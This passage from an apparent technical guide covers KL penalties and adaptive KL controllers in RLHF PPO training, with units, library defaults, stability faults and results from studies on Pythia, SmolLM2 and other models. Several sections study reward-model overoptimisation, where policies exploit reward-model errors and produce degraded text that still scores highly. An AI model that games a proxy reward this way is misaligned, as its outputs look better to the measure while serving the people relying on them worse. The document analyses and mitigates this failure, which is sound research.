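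PPO's own penalty, like clipping, does not limit total drift, and PyTorch's documentation groups the two as trust-region terms. Adapting β made little difference on the robot tasks in the PPO paper, where the best adaptive setting scored 0.02 more than the best fixed coefficient. Those results concern the stability of updates and do not show whether a controller helps keep a chat model near its reference.

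### Treating β as a learned multiplier

A KL budget is a constraint, and the standard way to handle a constraint is to give it a multiplier. For a budget *K*, the combined objective is

$$L(\pi,\beta)=\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,(\mathrm{KL}-K),\qquad \beta\ge 0$$

Training changes the policy to raise *L* and changes β to lower it. A gradient step on β with step size η gives

$$\beta\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \beta+\eta\,(\mathrm{KL}-K)\big)$$

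This rule is similar to the one used by Ziegler and colleagues. Both raise β when the KL is above the budget *K*, lower it when the KL is below *K*, and leave it unchanged when the two are equal. Their rule multiplies β instead of adding to it, so β can approach zero but never reach it, and the clip limits each change.

The multiplier update also sums past errors, so it overshoots for the same reason. The RLHF Book lecture on regularisation traces the control-theory view to Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, who applied PID (proportional, integral and derivative) controllers to the multiplier in 2020. The proportional term responds to the current error, the integral term to the sum of past errors, and the derivative term to how fast the error is changing.

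In the spring model, the proportional term helps by adding damping. If log β also rises by the current relative error, a KL 10% above the target immediately adds about 10% to β, and the damping term in the equation triples. With τ = 50 and a gain of 0.1, each peak is 3% as high as the one before instead of 37%, and a swing still lasts only about 110 updates. However, the proportional term also makes β more sensitive to noise, because each error in measuring the KL now affects β directly. With batches of 32, β would jump by about 10% from one update to the next.

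Better control of the KL does not guarantee a better policy. In the moon example, a controller with a target of 2.06 nats settles at β = 0.5, where the policy is worse than the untrained reference. The controller has no information about the gold reward, so it lowers β whenever the KL is below the target, whether or not moving further from the reference improves the replies.

Moskovitz et al. (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, constrain the reward-model scores instead of the KL divergence. They study rewards that combine several reward models, each with a point beyond which higher scores go with worse evaluations. Their method learns a multiplier for each reward model to keep its score from passing that point. This ties the feedback more closely to quality than a KL target does, but someone first has to find those points, which requires a better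 measure of quality than the reward models themselves.

### From default setting to optional extra

Early versions of TRL closely followed the 2019 work. Hugging Face's *Trainer* documentation page lists adaptive control as the default, with a starting β of 0.2, a target of 6, a horizon of 10,000 and batches of 256 replies. For a Gaussian optimum with σ = 1, a β of 0.2 gives a KL of 12.5 nats, about twice the target. Reaching the target requires a β of 0.29, and at these settings the controller needs at least 18,000 replies to raise it that far, even if β doesn't fall first. Anyone who kept the defaults for a shorter run could not expect the controller to correct the starting value.

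TRL still had the controller in version 0.11.4, but a later rewrite removed it. As of 2026, Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* page places PPO in the library's experimental module. The trainer uses a fixed coefficient of 0.05 and has no settings for a target or horizon.

verl still offers both kinds of control. According to verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* page, a user can choose "fixed" or "adaptive", with a starting coefficient of 0.001. However, the KL penalty in the reward is off by default, and so is the separate KL loss. Choosing "adaptive" has no effect unless the user also turns on the penalty in the reward. Trinity, another current library, also has both options, and AgentScope's *trinity.algorithm.kl_fn.kl_fn module* page gives it a fixed coefficient of 0.001 by default.

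| Code | Default | Starting β |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 (style tasks) | Adaptive | 0.15 |
| Early TRL | Adaptive | 0.2 |
| TRL, 2026 | Fixed | 0.05 |
| verl | No KL penalty; both kinds of control available | 0.001 |
| Trinity | Fixed; adaptive available | 0.001 |

The RLHF Book lecture describes the wider trend as a return to a small fixed β, or to no KL term in many recipes for reasoning models. It reports that GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and that recent Kimi models use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. In experiments for TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe uses β = 0.

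Much of this trend comes from training in which a program can check whether the answer is right. According to the lecture, rewards from such checks are much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models. Small chat models trained against a learned reward lack that protection, so the trend is weak evidence for dropping the penalty when training them.

A Hugging Face test provides better evidence that a fixed coefficient can work with a learned reward. It used the current TRL trainer on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that summarises Reddit posts, with 1 million replies and the KL coefficient left at its default, β = 0.05. GPT-4o mini preferred the PPO model's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the SFT model. The test had no adaptive run for comparison. By the Gaussian formula, this coefficient would allow a divergence of 200 nats, so a project that copies it but trains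 for longer or with larger updates could reach a very different KL.

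## What a target KL setting means

Configuration files usually give the target KL as a number without a unit, such as 6. In Hugging Face's older PPO trainer, the unit is nats per reply. The trainer adds up the log-ratios of each reply's tokens, averages these totals over the batch and passes the result to the controller. For the reply ", he would", the three log-ratios add up to 0.26 nats and average 0.087 nats per token. For a 500-token reply, the total is 500 times the per-token average.

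### Where the 6 comes from

Ziegler and colleagues set a target KL of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment. They used 8 in a mock task where a sentiment classifier replaced the labellers. All three tasks had continuations of 24 tokens, so 6 nats averaged 0.25 nats per token. For summaries, which could run to 75 tokens, they fixed β and set no target.

The 2023 post by Huang and colleagues lists a target of 6 for both styles. Their learning curves closely match those of OpenAI's code, so the released code probably used 6 for sentiment too, even though the target in the paper is 10. By the Gaussian formula, the best policy gains 3.5 standard deviations of reward at 6 nats and 4.5 at 10, so results from the two settings are not directly comparable.

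Early versions of Hugging Face's TRL used a default target KL of 6 for every task, including chat, although the number came from 24-token story continuations. The documentation did not give a unit or reply length. Version 0.11's documentation still listed the same default.

### The same target on longer replies

The table shows what a target of 6 nats per reply allows at different lengths. The third column assumes that, at every position, the reference gives two tokens a probability of 50% each and the policy favours one of them by the same amount. The 53-token row matches the default reply length in Hugging Face's current trainer.

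| Tokens per reply | Nats per token | Probability of the favoured token | Target that would allow 0.25 nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.25 | 84% | 6 |
| 53 | 0.11 | 73% | 13 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 62% | 50 |
| 500 | 0.012 | 58% | 125 |

If the KL target is a fixed total for the whole response, the policy can develop a strong preference at every position of a 24-token response. The same target spread over 500 tokens allows about a twentieth as much KL per token, so the policy can barely depart from an even choice.

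Some changes add the same divergence at any reply length, so the target should not necessarily grow in proportion to length, as it does in the last column. If the policy learns to give only the kind of reply that the reference gives one time in 400, the divergence is ln 400, or about 6 nats, whether those replies have 24 tokens or 500. Choosing a short, clear explanation of the moon landing over a long one about rocket stages is a change of this kind. Using simpler words throughout the explanation, by contrast, adds some divergence at nearly every token. Training usually produces both kinds of change, so a suitable target for long replies probably lies between 6 nats and the figure in the last column. Finding it requires measuring reply quality.

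### When replies grow during training

Suppose a policy's replies grow from an average of 100 tokens to 200, while the wording still contributes 0.05 nats of KL per token. The wording's contribution then rises from 5 nats per reply to 10. If the reference has a 1% chance of ending its reply after each token and the policy has a 0.5% chance, the average length doubles, but the difference in stopping probability adds only 0.31 nats per reply.

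With a target of 6, the controller raises β, even though the policy's choice of words is no further from the reference than before. The KL penalty is also larger for long replies. At β = 0.1, the extra 100 tokens reduce the reward by 0.5 points. This helps if the reward model overrates length, but it unintentionally discourages longer answers when the prompts need them.

When replies get shorter, the opposite problem occurs: total KL can fall while KL per token rises, and the controller then lowers β. A project needs to track KL both per reply and per token to tell these cases apart. The older Hugging Face trainer logs the mean reply length as `tokens/responses_len_mean`, so dividing `objective/kl` by that number gives KL in nats per token.

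### What 6 nats per token would mean

An average log-ratio of 6 per token would mean that the policy typically gives the token it chooses about 400 (e⁶) times the probability that the reference model gives it. Because no probability can exceed 1, the reference model's probability for such a token would typically be 0.25% or less. Over a 53-token reply, the divergence would be 318 nats.

A policy could reach a KL of 6 nats per token only by consistently choosing tokens that the reference model almost never produces. A target that high would therefore not restrain a policy that still wrote normal text. The controller would keep lowering β, as it does for any target the policy cannot reach.

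Anyone copying a KL target from a paper should check the unit in the paper's code, because the wording may not match it. Haque and colleagues, for example, describe their target as a mean per-token KL of 6 nats, but they used TRL, whose older trainer passes the controller the total KL per reply.

The opposite mistake makes the KL constraint far too strict. If someone intends a target of 0.1 nats per token but the code sums KL over tokens, the target allows only 0.0002 nats per token in a 500-token reply, and the policy can hardly change.

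Some libraries leave the unit of the KL target unclear. verl's documentation refers readers to the source code for the meaning of `target_kl`, but the source code describes the controller's input only as the "current KL divergence value". The unit therefore depends on the code that measures the KL before calling the controller.

Logs can also mix per-token and per-reply figures. An older Hugging Face logging page describes `ppo/mean_non_score_reward` as the KL multiplied by its coefficient, which would be 1.2 for a KL of 6 nats and β = 0.2. The trainer's code instead averages the penalty over tokens and makes it negative, so it logs −0.05 for 24-token replies. Someone reading that figure as a total per reply would think the penalty was 24 times weaker than it is. Hugging Face documents the current trainer's corresponding metric, `objective/non_score_reward`, as a sum over the reply.

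### Settings and logs with similar names

The controller's target is easy to confuse with settings and logs that concern the policy's distance from the version that sampled the current batch.

| Name in the older TRL trainer | Distance from | Unit | Default | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `target` | Frozen reference | Nats per reply | 6 | Controller adjusts β to hold this distance |
| `target_kl` | Policy that sampled the batch | Nats per token | 1, with early stopping off | Can end the round's gradient steps early |
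| `approxkl` | Policy that sampled the batch | Nats per token | – | Appears in the logs only |

In verl, `target_kl` sets the KL controller's target, but the older TRL trainer uses the same name for its early-stopping setting. With a value of 6 copied from verl, the TRL trainer would allow 9 nats per token before stopping early, and its controller would still use its own default target.

TRL's default stopping threshold of 1.5 is very loose. Early in a run of OpenAI's code, Huang and colleagues recorded an `approxkl` of 0.0004. With optimiser settings that made the updates too large, it rose to 0.0024, still about 600 times below the threshold. Someone who turns on early stopping without lowering `target_kl` therefore gets almost no protection from oversized updates. The check runs after the optimiser has changed the weights, so it can prevent further steps but not undo the last one.

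The policy can be far from the reference even when `approxkl` is low, because many small updates can add up to a large divergence. In the trainer's code, `objective/kl` is the divergence from the reference, although Hugging Face's older logging page describes it as the divergence "between the old and new policies". In its current documentation, Hugging Face warns that `policy/approxkl_avg`, which compares successive policies, is not the same as `objective/kl`.

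### How reward scale changes the setting

The scale of the reward scores changes the best policy when β is fixed, but with a KL target it changes only the β that the controller settles on. The Gaussian formula gives the following values.

| Standard deviation of scores | KL at the optimum if β = 0.2 | β needed for 6 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1 nats | 0.14 |
| 1 | 12.5 nats | 0.29 |
| 2 | 50 nats | 0.58 |

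A KL target removes the effect of the scores' scale only if the controller has enough time to adjust β. With a horizon of 10,000, raising β from 0.2 to 0.58 takes at least 53,000 replies. In a shorter run, the scale still affects the final policy.

The standard deviation in this formula is the spread of scores among replies to the same prompt. Ziegler and colleagues normalised scores over all prompts and replies together, which also includes differences between prompts. Those differences don't affect the best policy, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change how its replies compare. If they account for half of the total variance, the optimum at β = 0.2 is 6.25 nats from the reference instead of 12.5, and the β needed for 6 nats falls from 0.29 to 0.20. A project can measure the spread within prompts by sampling several replies to each of a few hundred prompts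 and scoring them.

The older Hugging Face trainer has an option, off by default, to divide scores by a running standard deviation updated with each batch. The divisor changes as the policy's scores change, so a fixed β does not keep the same value relative to the reward model's original scores.

### How sampling temperature changes it

Temperature affects how much divergence a change in wording causes. Suppose the reference gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 1. These become 96% and 4% at temperature 0.7, and 99% and 1% at 0.5. A policy that always chose the rarer token would diverge from the reference by 2.3 nats at temperature 1, 3.2 at 0.7 and 4.4 at 0.5. If it always chose the more common token, the divergence would be only 0.11, 0.04 and 0.01 nats. At a lower temperature, the same target therefore leaves less room for unusual wording and more for predictable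 wording.

Ziegler and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for the style tasks, so their target of 6 nats applies to replies sampled at that temperature. They built the temperature into the starting model, so sampling from such a model at temperature 0.7 applies it twice, for an effective temperature of 0.49.

The older Hugging Face trainer computes log-probabilities from the unscaled logits. If a user sets a temperature of 0.7 only for generating replies, the log-probabilities no longer match the distribution the replies were sampled from, so the KL estimate is wrong and can be negative. The controller then holds this estimate at the target of 6, while the true divergence may be quite different.

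### Choosing and reporting a target

A small project can choose a target with a short pilot run.

1. Fix the sampling temperature, the maximum reply length and the reward normalisation, since changing any of them later changes what the target means.
2. Find the line of code that passes the KL to the controller. Check whether it sums or averages over tokens, and compare its output with a hand calculation for a few replies.
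3. Train briefly at two or three fixed values of β and save checkpoints along the way. For each checkpoint, record KL per reply, KL per token and mean reply length.
4. Ask people, or a judge independent of the reward model, to compare the checkpoints' replies with the reference's. Set the target at or slightly below the KL of the best checkpoint, and start the main run with the β that produced it. The amount of comparison data also affects how large a budget is safe, as a later section explains.
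5. During the main run, watch the reply length and both KL figures. If the replies become much longer or shorter, repeat the comparison before relying on the old target.

"Target KL = 6" is not enough information to reproduce a run. A fuller description, with invented figures, might read: "We set a target KL of 6 nats per reply from the SFT model, summed over tokens and averaged over replies using k1. The final KL was 6.4 nats at a mean length of 120 tokens. We used a temperature of 0.7 for both sampling and log-probabilities. The standard deviation of reward within prompts was 0.7. β rose from 0.15 to 0.21." The final KL belongs in the description because a short run can finish far from its target.

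## What keeps training stable in small models

Lowering the KL target or raising β fixes only some failures in PPO training. A run with a sensible KL target can still fail if the optimiser takes oversized steps or a software fault stops the weights from changing.

### Fifteen runs below 500 million parameters

For their July 2026 study, Haque and colleagues trained Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and SmolLM2 models with 135 and 360 million. They ran PPO once for each of the 15 combinations of these five models with three text collections, which were TinyStories (simple children's stories), CNN/DailyMail (news) and Wikitext-103 (encyclopedia articles).

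All the runs trained LoRA adapters, with larger adapters for larger models, and their other settings were the same. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, PPO's clip limit was 0.2 and the target KL was 6 nats. The researchers judged each run by having the model continue 200 held-out prompts before and after PPO and comparing the mean reward-model scores. They also describe three faults that can ruin training in models this small.

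PPO training can fail because of the software that handles LoRA. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produces a small adapter for the base model, and some combinations of libraries mark that adapter as non-trainable when they load it for PPO. The run looks normal because the policy still writes replies, the reward model scores them and the code computes a loss, but no weights change. Haque and colleagues merge the SFT adapter into the base model's weights and attach a new adapter whose initial contribution is zero. The policy therefore starts out identical to the SFT model but can now learn, and a frozen copy of the merged model serves as the reference. A KL that stays at zero after several updates is a sign that the adapter isn't training.

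Low numerical precision causes a different failure. Many projects save memory with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with about eight binary digits of precision. Between 4 and 8, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/32 apart. In the earlier example reply ", he would", the token "he" has a log-probability of −4.9980 under the reference and −5.0406 under the policy, a difference of −0.043. In bfloat16 these round to −5 and −5.03125, which shrinks the difference to −0.031. Logits are larger, so their rounding errors can be larger too. For the same text, Huang and colleagues report GPT-2 logits of around −111, where neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.5 apart. Rounding can shift such a logit by 0.25, which changes the token's odds by up to 28%. By comparison, PPO's clip is meant to limit the change in a token's probability to 20% over a whole round.

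Haque and colleagues report importance ratios above one million during the first steps in models with fewer than 200 million parameters. They attribute these ratios to rounding in the subtraction of two similar log-probabilities, but this can't be the full explanation. A ratio of one million requires log-probabilities that differ by 13.8, and bfloat16 numbers of that size are only 1/16 apart. Larger errors must have arisen earlier, either inside the network or in the weight update.

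Their remedy is to run the whole PPO loop in 32-bit arithmetic. This takes little memory for small models. Four copies of a 410-million-parameter model take 6.6 GB at that precision, while four copies of a 7-billion-parameter model would take 112 GB. Larger models may not need 32-bit arithmetic throughout. In 2024, Huang and colleagues completed training runs on Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters in mixed precision, which does part of the arithmetic in bfloat16.

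The remaining fault is collapse, in which a few extreme reward scores push the policy towards incoherent text that the reference almost never produces. Haque and colleagues use three safeguards against it. They whiten the scores in each batch and cut off anything beyond three standard deviations. They skip a minibatch if its average importance ratio exceeds 5. They also save the trainable weights before each step and restore them if any weight becomes infinite or undefined.

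The last two safeguards mainly detect numerical faults. For replies sampled from the previous policy, the importance ratio has an expected value of exactly 1, no matter how far the policy has moved, so an average of 5 suggests a numerical fault or a few enormous ratios. The paper's formula compares the policy with the SFT model instead, which is equivalent at the start of training. The safeguard that restores old weights doesn't catch a policy that has learned to write nonsense, because its weights are still finite numbers.

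### What the fifteen runs achieved

The table gives the change in mean reward-model score after PPO. The number in brackets is the SFT model's perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. Bold marks changes whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Model | TinyStories | CNN/DailyMail | Wikitext-103 |
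|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | −0.075 (51.4) | −0.187 (70.3) | −0.062 (115.1) |
| SmolLM2-135M | +0.226 (7.0) | −0.194 (18.8) | +0.015 (24.4) |
| Pythia-160M | +0.238 (13.5) | −0.198 (29.4) | +0.044 (53.5) |
| SmolLM2-360M | **+0.724** (5.3) | −0.001 (12.7) | **+0.272** (16.7) |
| Pythia-410M | **+1.355** (6.5) | −0.259 (16.2) | **−1.043** (25.4) |

No model with a perplexity above 20 gained more than 0.2, while five of the eight below 20 did. Haque and colleagues conclude that PPO helps a small model when its SFT version is already fluent and its reward model is informative, and that parameter count matters less. They suggest using PPO when perplexity is below 20. Between 20 and 50, they think improving the SFT data or using a larger adapter may be a better use of effort, and above 50 they expect no benefit from PPO.

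The type of text explains the pattern about as well as perplexity does. No model gained on CNN/DailyMail, including the three with a perplexity below 20, whereas four of the five gained on TinyStories. Across all 15 runs, perplexity and gain have a moderate rank correlation of −0.55. Pythia and SmolLM2 also split text into tokens differently, so their perplexities are not exactly comparable. A perplexity of 20 is a reasonable warning threshold for these datasets, but a project with other data would have to find its own.

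Of the three significant gains, the two on TinyStories are clear. The third, for SmolLM2-360M on Wikitext-103, is less certain because its interval runs from 0.04 to 0.50, and one false positive would not be surprising in 15 tests at the 5% level. The intervals cover only differences between prompts. Each combination was run once, so they don't measure how much the result would change with another random seed.

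A larger problem is that the score comes from the reward model that PPO optimised. The reported win rates, which reach 59.9%, are calculated from the same scores, so they aren't independent evidence. The study therefore shows that PPO can raise the proxy reward of a 360-million-parameter model, but it is unknown whether people would prefer the text. In all three cases where the score rose significantly, word overlap with the original text fell, most sharply on Wikitext-103 (from 0.206 to 0.141). Overlap is a crude measure for open-ended writing, but it is one of the few in the study that don't depend on the reward model.

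A reward model trained on synthetic pairs of intact and damaged text provides little useful training signal for a policy that already writes fluently. This may be why the news runs did not improve, but confirming it would require a test with human comparisons.

The same reward model scored the PPO-trained SmolLM2-360M above two public instruction-tuned models of similar size on TinyStories and Wikitext-103, but the SFT version had already outscored both. On CNN/DailyMail, SmolLM2's own instruction-tuned version scored 3.08, compared with 2.36 for the PPO model.

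Haque and colleagues name the 6-nat KL target as one of the two main controls on convergence, but every run used the same target and the published results don't include the final KL. In runs this short, the usual controller settings barely change β. The policies may never have approached the target. Pythia-410M's gain of 1.355 is a third of a standard deviation of its scores. By the Gaussian formula, an optimal policy needs only about 0.05 nats of KL to achieve a gain of that size.

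The test of the safeguards also covers only Pythia-70M on TinyStories. Loading the SFT adapter directly into the trainer didn't change the reward at all. Making the adapter trainable by hand, with no reference model, failed on the first minibatch. The run with all the safeguards finished, but its reward fell by 0.075. The test doesn't show which safeguards are needed, because the versions differed in several ways at once.

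### Whether β = 0.05 is critical

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) compared many variations of PPO on 7-billion-parameter models trained to be helpful and harmless. With a basic version, the reward rose and the training loss settled down, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the replies to be better. The policy had learned patterns that the reward model scored too highly. Its replies grew longer and more predictable, and its KL divergence from the SFT model rose. The researchers recommend monitoring reply length, perplexity and KL, because the problem did not show in the reward or the loss.

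Dividing the rewards by their running standard deviation made no difference to stability. Normalising the rewards and clipping them to a narrow range kept training steady for a while, but the same trends continued, which suggests that training would have collapsed later. Changing PPO's clip limit had little effect. Only a KL penalty or an entropy bonus gave lasting stability, and changing the entropy bonus's threshold by 10% made training fail. With β = 0.05 and several other changes, including normalised rewards and a pretrained value function, training stayed stable for 10,000 steps.

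Zheng and colleagues contrast this with Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, in which Anthropic used β = 0.001 and found that the penalty had no significant effect. The two results conflict less than they seem to. For a policy 20 nats from the reference, the penalty is 0.02 points at β = 0.001 and 1 point at β = 0.05. A penalty of 0.02 points could hardly affect training, so we can't infer from Anthropic's result what a penalty 50 times larger would have done.

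A difference in reward scale is unlikely to explain that gap. For β = 0.001 to constrain the policy as strongly as β = 0.05 does with normalised rewards, the scores would need a standard deviation of 0.02. If the scores are log-odds, as in most reward models, a reward model with so little spread would predict almost even odds for every pair of replies and would be useless for training. Anthropic's policies therefore improved with almost no penalty. It remains unclear why Zheng and colleagues' policies could not.

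Model size may be part of the answer. Anthropic found that reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL, but Zheng and colleagues report that this relationship was weak in their smaller models. Run length probably matters too. Zheng and colleagues' unpenalised runs looked healthy at first and went wrong later, so a shorter experiment could have missed the problem. Even in Anthropic's split-data experiment, described earlier, the gains stopped carrying over to a second reward model after about 150,000 samples.

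How tightly a β of 0.05 constrains the policy also depends on reward clipping. If a code base clips scores to ±0.3, one of the ranges that Zheng and colleagues tested, no policy can gain more than 0.6 points over the reference. The optimal policy's KL penalty can't exceed its gain in reward, so at β = 0.05 it is at most 12 nats from the reference. Without clipping, the Gaussian formula gives a distance of 200 nats for scores with a standard deviation of 1. Anyone who copies the coefficient without the clipping could therefore get a much weaker constraint.

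### When the value function fails first

The most direct test of different values of the KL coefficient β comes from *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which used grid searches to tune PPO on OpenLLaMA-3B. Between β = 0.3 and β = 0.05, a lower coefficient gave a higher final reward, as theory predicts. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached its best reward and ended up worse than at 0.05. This pattern appeared across more than 20 runs.

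This collapse looked quite different from the one Zheng and colleagues describe. The policy suddenly started refusing to answer or breaking off mid-sentence, and its replies became shorter. The reward also dropped, so the policy was not exploiting the reward model.

The value function's loss rose sharply before the collapse or at the same time, which suggests that the value function was the cause. This is plausible because wrong value predictions lead to wrong advantages, which can make good tokens less likely and bad ones more likely. Lin and colleagues tried higher, lower and changing learning rates for the value function but saw no significant improvement.

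Restarting helped more. After a collapse, they went back to the policy from three rounds earlier and trained a new value function alone for one round before resuming. Training still collapsed easily after another 10 to 20 rounds, but by then the policy had reached a much higher reward. The results are consistent with Zheng and colleagues' advice to train the value function before updating the policy.

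Lin and colleagues settled on 512 replies per round because training was unstable with 128 or 2,048. Zheng and colleagues used 128 without trouble, but at half the learning rate, so a good number of replies per round probably depends on the learning rate.

| Study | Policy | Weights trained | Learning rate | Replies per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haque and colleagues | 70–410M | LoRA | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 32 |
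| Huang and colleagues, 2024 | 1–6.9B | All | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 512 |
| Lin and colleagues | 3B | All | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 512 |
| Lin and colleagues | 3B | LoRA | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 512 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 7B | All | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 128 |

Lin and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA than for full training. They note that LoRA runs may reach a higher reward, because models trained without LoRA collapse before reaching their best performance.

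RLHF can make a model forget abilities it learned in pretraining, such as translation and reading comprehension. This loss is called the "alignment tax". In one study, raising the KL coefficient β from 0.05 to 0.2 reduced the forgetting somewhat, but averaging the weights of the models from before and after RLHF preserved more ability for the same reward. A project that mainly wants to avoid forgetting may therefore benefit more from averaging weights than from a stricter KL limit.

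### Low-rank adapters with no penalty

LoRA may make the penalty less important. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* compares training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with several versions of the penalty and without one. The adapters contained about 0.2% as many parameters as the model. The researchers used β = 0.02 and ran each setup three times. Language models then judged the trained models' answers to 805 instructions against those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

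| Penalty, subtracted from the reward | Win rate after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| k1 | 46.7% |
| k1, with negative values set to zero | 47.5% |
| k2 | 47.1% |
| k3 | 49.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 49.8% |
| None | 48.2% |

Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the policy and the reference each are from their average. The SFT model's win rate was 37.0%, so every version improved on it. The differences between the versions are small, and their ranking is uncertain because the choice of 805 prompts alone gives each win rate a sampling error of about 1.8 percentage points.

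The policy did move further without a penalty. By step 180, its KL was six times that of the k1 version. Its replies were also longer, averaging 218 tokens on a test that asked for short biographies, compared with 171 for the version with a KL penalty and 121 for the SFT model.

Across all the runs, win rates were highest when the KL was between about 0.05 and 0.12 nats per token, and they fell at higher values. For a 200-token reply, that range is 10 to 24 nats, so a target of 6 nats per reply would have stopped a policy writing replies of that length before it reached its best results.

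The researchers suggest that LoRA itself restrains the policy, because it leaves most of the weights frozen. They could not test this because they lacked the hardware to train the full model without a KL penalty. The penalty they removed was also weak, at 0.4 points for a divergence of 20 nats. Their results support leaving out a weak penalty in a short LoRA run, but don't show that a long run is safe without one.

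There is some evidence that LoRA preserves factual accuracy. In the biographies, 39.7% of the SFT model's factual statements were correct, compared with 39.4% after LoRA training with a KL penalty and 38.4% after LoRA training without one. A public model with all its weights trained by PPO scored 34.5%, but it came from a separate project and wrote longer biographies, so LoRA may not account for the whole difference.

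### An optimiser setting that made early updates too large

A small difference between the PyTorch and TensorFlow versions of Adam caused one of the clearest instabilities on record. Adam is an optimiser that divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. It adds a small constant, ε, to the divisor so that tiny gradients don't lead to large steps, but the two libraries add ε at different points in the calculation. With Adam's usual settings, PyTorch's ε is effectively about 32 times smaller than TensorFlow's at the first step, and the difference fades over a few thousand steps.

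For a weight with a gradient of 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁵, PyTorch's first step is 30% larger than TensorFlow's. For a gradient of 10⁻⁶, it is 29 times larger. A weight with a gradient that small should hardly move at the start, but it takes about 9% of a full step in PyTorch, compared with 0.3% in TensorFlow.

In their 2023 post, Huang and colleagues measured the effect by running the same replies and rewards through both versions of Adam. After two epochs, the approximate KL from the starting policy was six times larger with PyTorch's Adam. Importance ratios ranged from 0.40 to 1.81, compared with 0.74 to 1.23 in OpenAI's code, and clipping affected 2.0% of tokens instead of 0.5%. When they rewrote Adam in TensorFlow's style, the results matched those from OpenAI's code almost exactly.

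The instability was worse in larger models. The smallest GPT-2 performed about equally well with both versions, while GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, had much larger spikes in KL and reward, including the 17.5-nat spike mentioned earlier, which occurred in one of its runs. A lower KL target would not have made the first steps smaller.

Gradually increasing the learning rate at the start of training, known as warm-up, is a simpler protection than rewriting the optimiser. Zheng and colleagues warmed up over the first 10% of steps. Hugging Face's current PPO trainer has no warm-up by default and sets the optimiser's ε to 10⁻⁸, which restrains tiny gradients even less. The command for its 1-billion-parameter benchmark changes neither setting, and that run succeeded. These defaults therefore don't always cause problems, but they are worth checking when KL jumps in the first few rounds.

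### The Pythia summarisation runs

Summarising Reddit posts is a useful test because several groups have tried it with similar code. In 2023, Huang and colleagues tried to reproduce the original summarisation results but gave up. The reward rose, but training was brittle and the summaries showed signs of overfitting.

In 2024, Huang and colleagues successfully trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size, β = 0.05 and 1 million replies per run. GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries over human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

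Two runs of the 1-billion-parameter model went wrong, ending with KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. GPT-3.5 chose their summaries over the human ones less than 20% of the time, and some of the text had no spaces between words, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". Yet both runs scored higher than the others on the training objective, which is the reward after the KL penalty.

The failure was likely because the reward model was weak and the KL penalty was too small to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. At β = 0.05, a divergence of 85 nats reduces the reward by only 4.25 points. The 1-billion-parameter reward model's scores had a standard deviation of about 1.7 on the validation data, so the policy could offset the penalty with text that the model overrated by two or three standard deviations. The same reward model disagreed with GPT-3.5 more often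 than not.

Hugging Face's benchmark used a 1-billion-parameter SFT model and reward model from the same study, with the same β and number of replies. PPO raised the judge's preference rate from 33.0% to 64.7%. The same recipe can therefore produce either a good model or gibberish. With only one benchmark run, it is unclear whether the later code is safer or the seed was lucky. A small project should train with several seeds before it trusts a value of β. Lin and colleagues used several seeds for PPO in general, running three with their final settings and keeping the best model.

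Huang and colleagues also tested reward whitening, which Haque and colleagues recommend as a safeguard. Whitening made the Pythia summaries shorter, and GPT-3.5 chose them less often. It may still help if scores have extreme outliers, but it can change what the policy learns as well as how steadily it learns.

### What a tighter KL limit can fix

The logs often show which kind of failure has occurred, and so whether a tighter KL limit is likely to help.

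| What the logs show | Likely cause | Effect of a tighter KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| KL stays at zero | Frozen weights | None |
| Huge ratios or undefined numbers in the first rounds | Low precision or another numerical fault | None, since the KL reading is also unreliable |
| KL jumps past its target early on | Optimiser steps too large | Small, because the penalty rises only after the jump |
| Value loss jumps, then reward and reply length drop | Failing value function | Can prevent or delay it |
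| Reward and KL climb while independent judges like the replies less | Policy exploits the reward model | Limits the damage |
| KL is low and reward stays flat | Uninformative reward, weak SFT model or too strict a limit | None, or makes it worse |

The evidence is strongest for exploitation of the reward model. Zheng and colleagues' runs lasted longer with a KL penalty, and a working KL limit of 20 nats would have ruled out both failed Pythia policies. That limit would not have corrected the reward model, though, and the policy could still have learned smaller errors within it.

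The evidence on value-function failures comes from one 3-billion-parameter model. A higher β probably helps with these failures because it slows changes to the policy, so the value function can keep up. A lower learning rate or a pretrained value function addresses the cause more directly.

All of these comparisons changed β or the form of the penalty. None tried several KL targets on the same model, so they can't show whether 6 nats is better than 3 or 12. *A Comedy of Estimators*, the 2025 comparison described earlier, tried several values of β on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, but its rewards came from checking answers against known solutions. A sweep of KL targets for a small chat model would need a learned reward, several seeds per target and a judge independent of the reward model.

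The KL limit is the wrong setting to adjust for Pythia-410M on Wikitext-103. The model's reward fell by 1.043, as measured by the same reward model that PPO was optimising against, so the optimisation itself failed. A tighter limit could have reduced this drop only by keeping the policy closer to the SFT model, which already had a higher reward without any PPO training.
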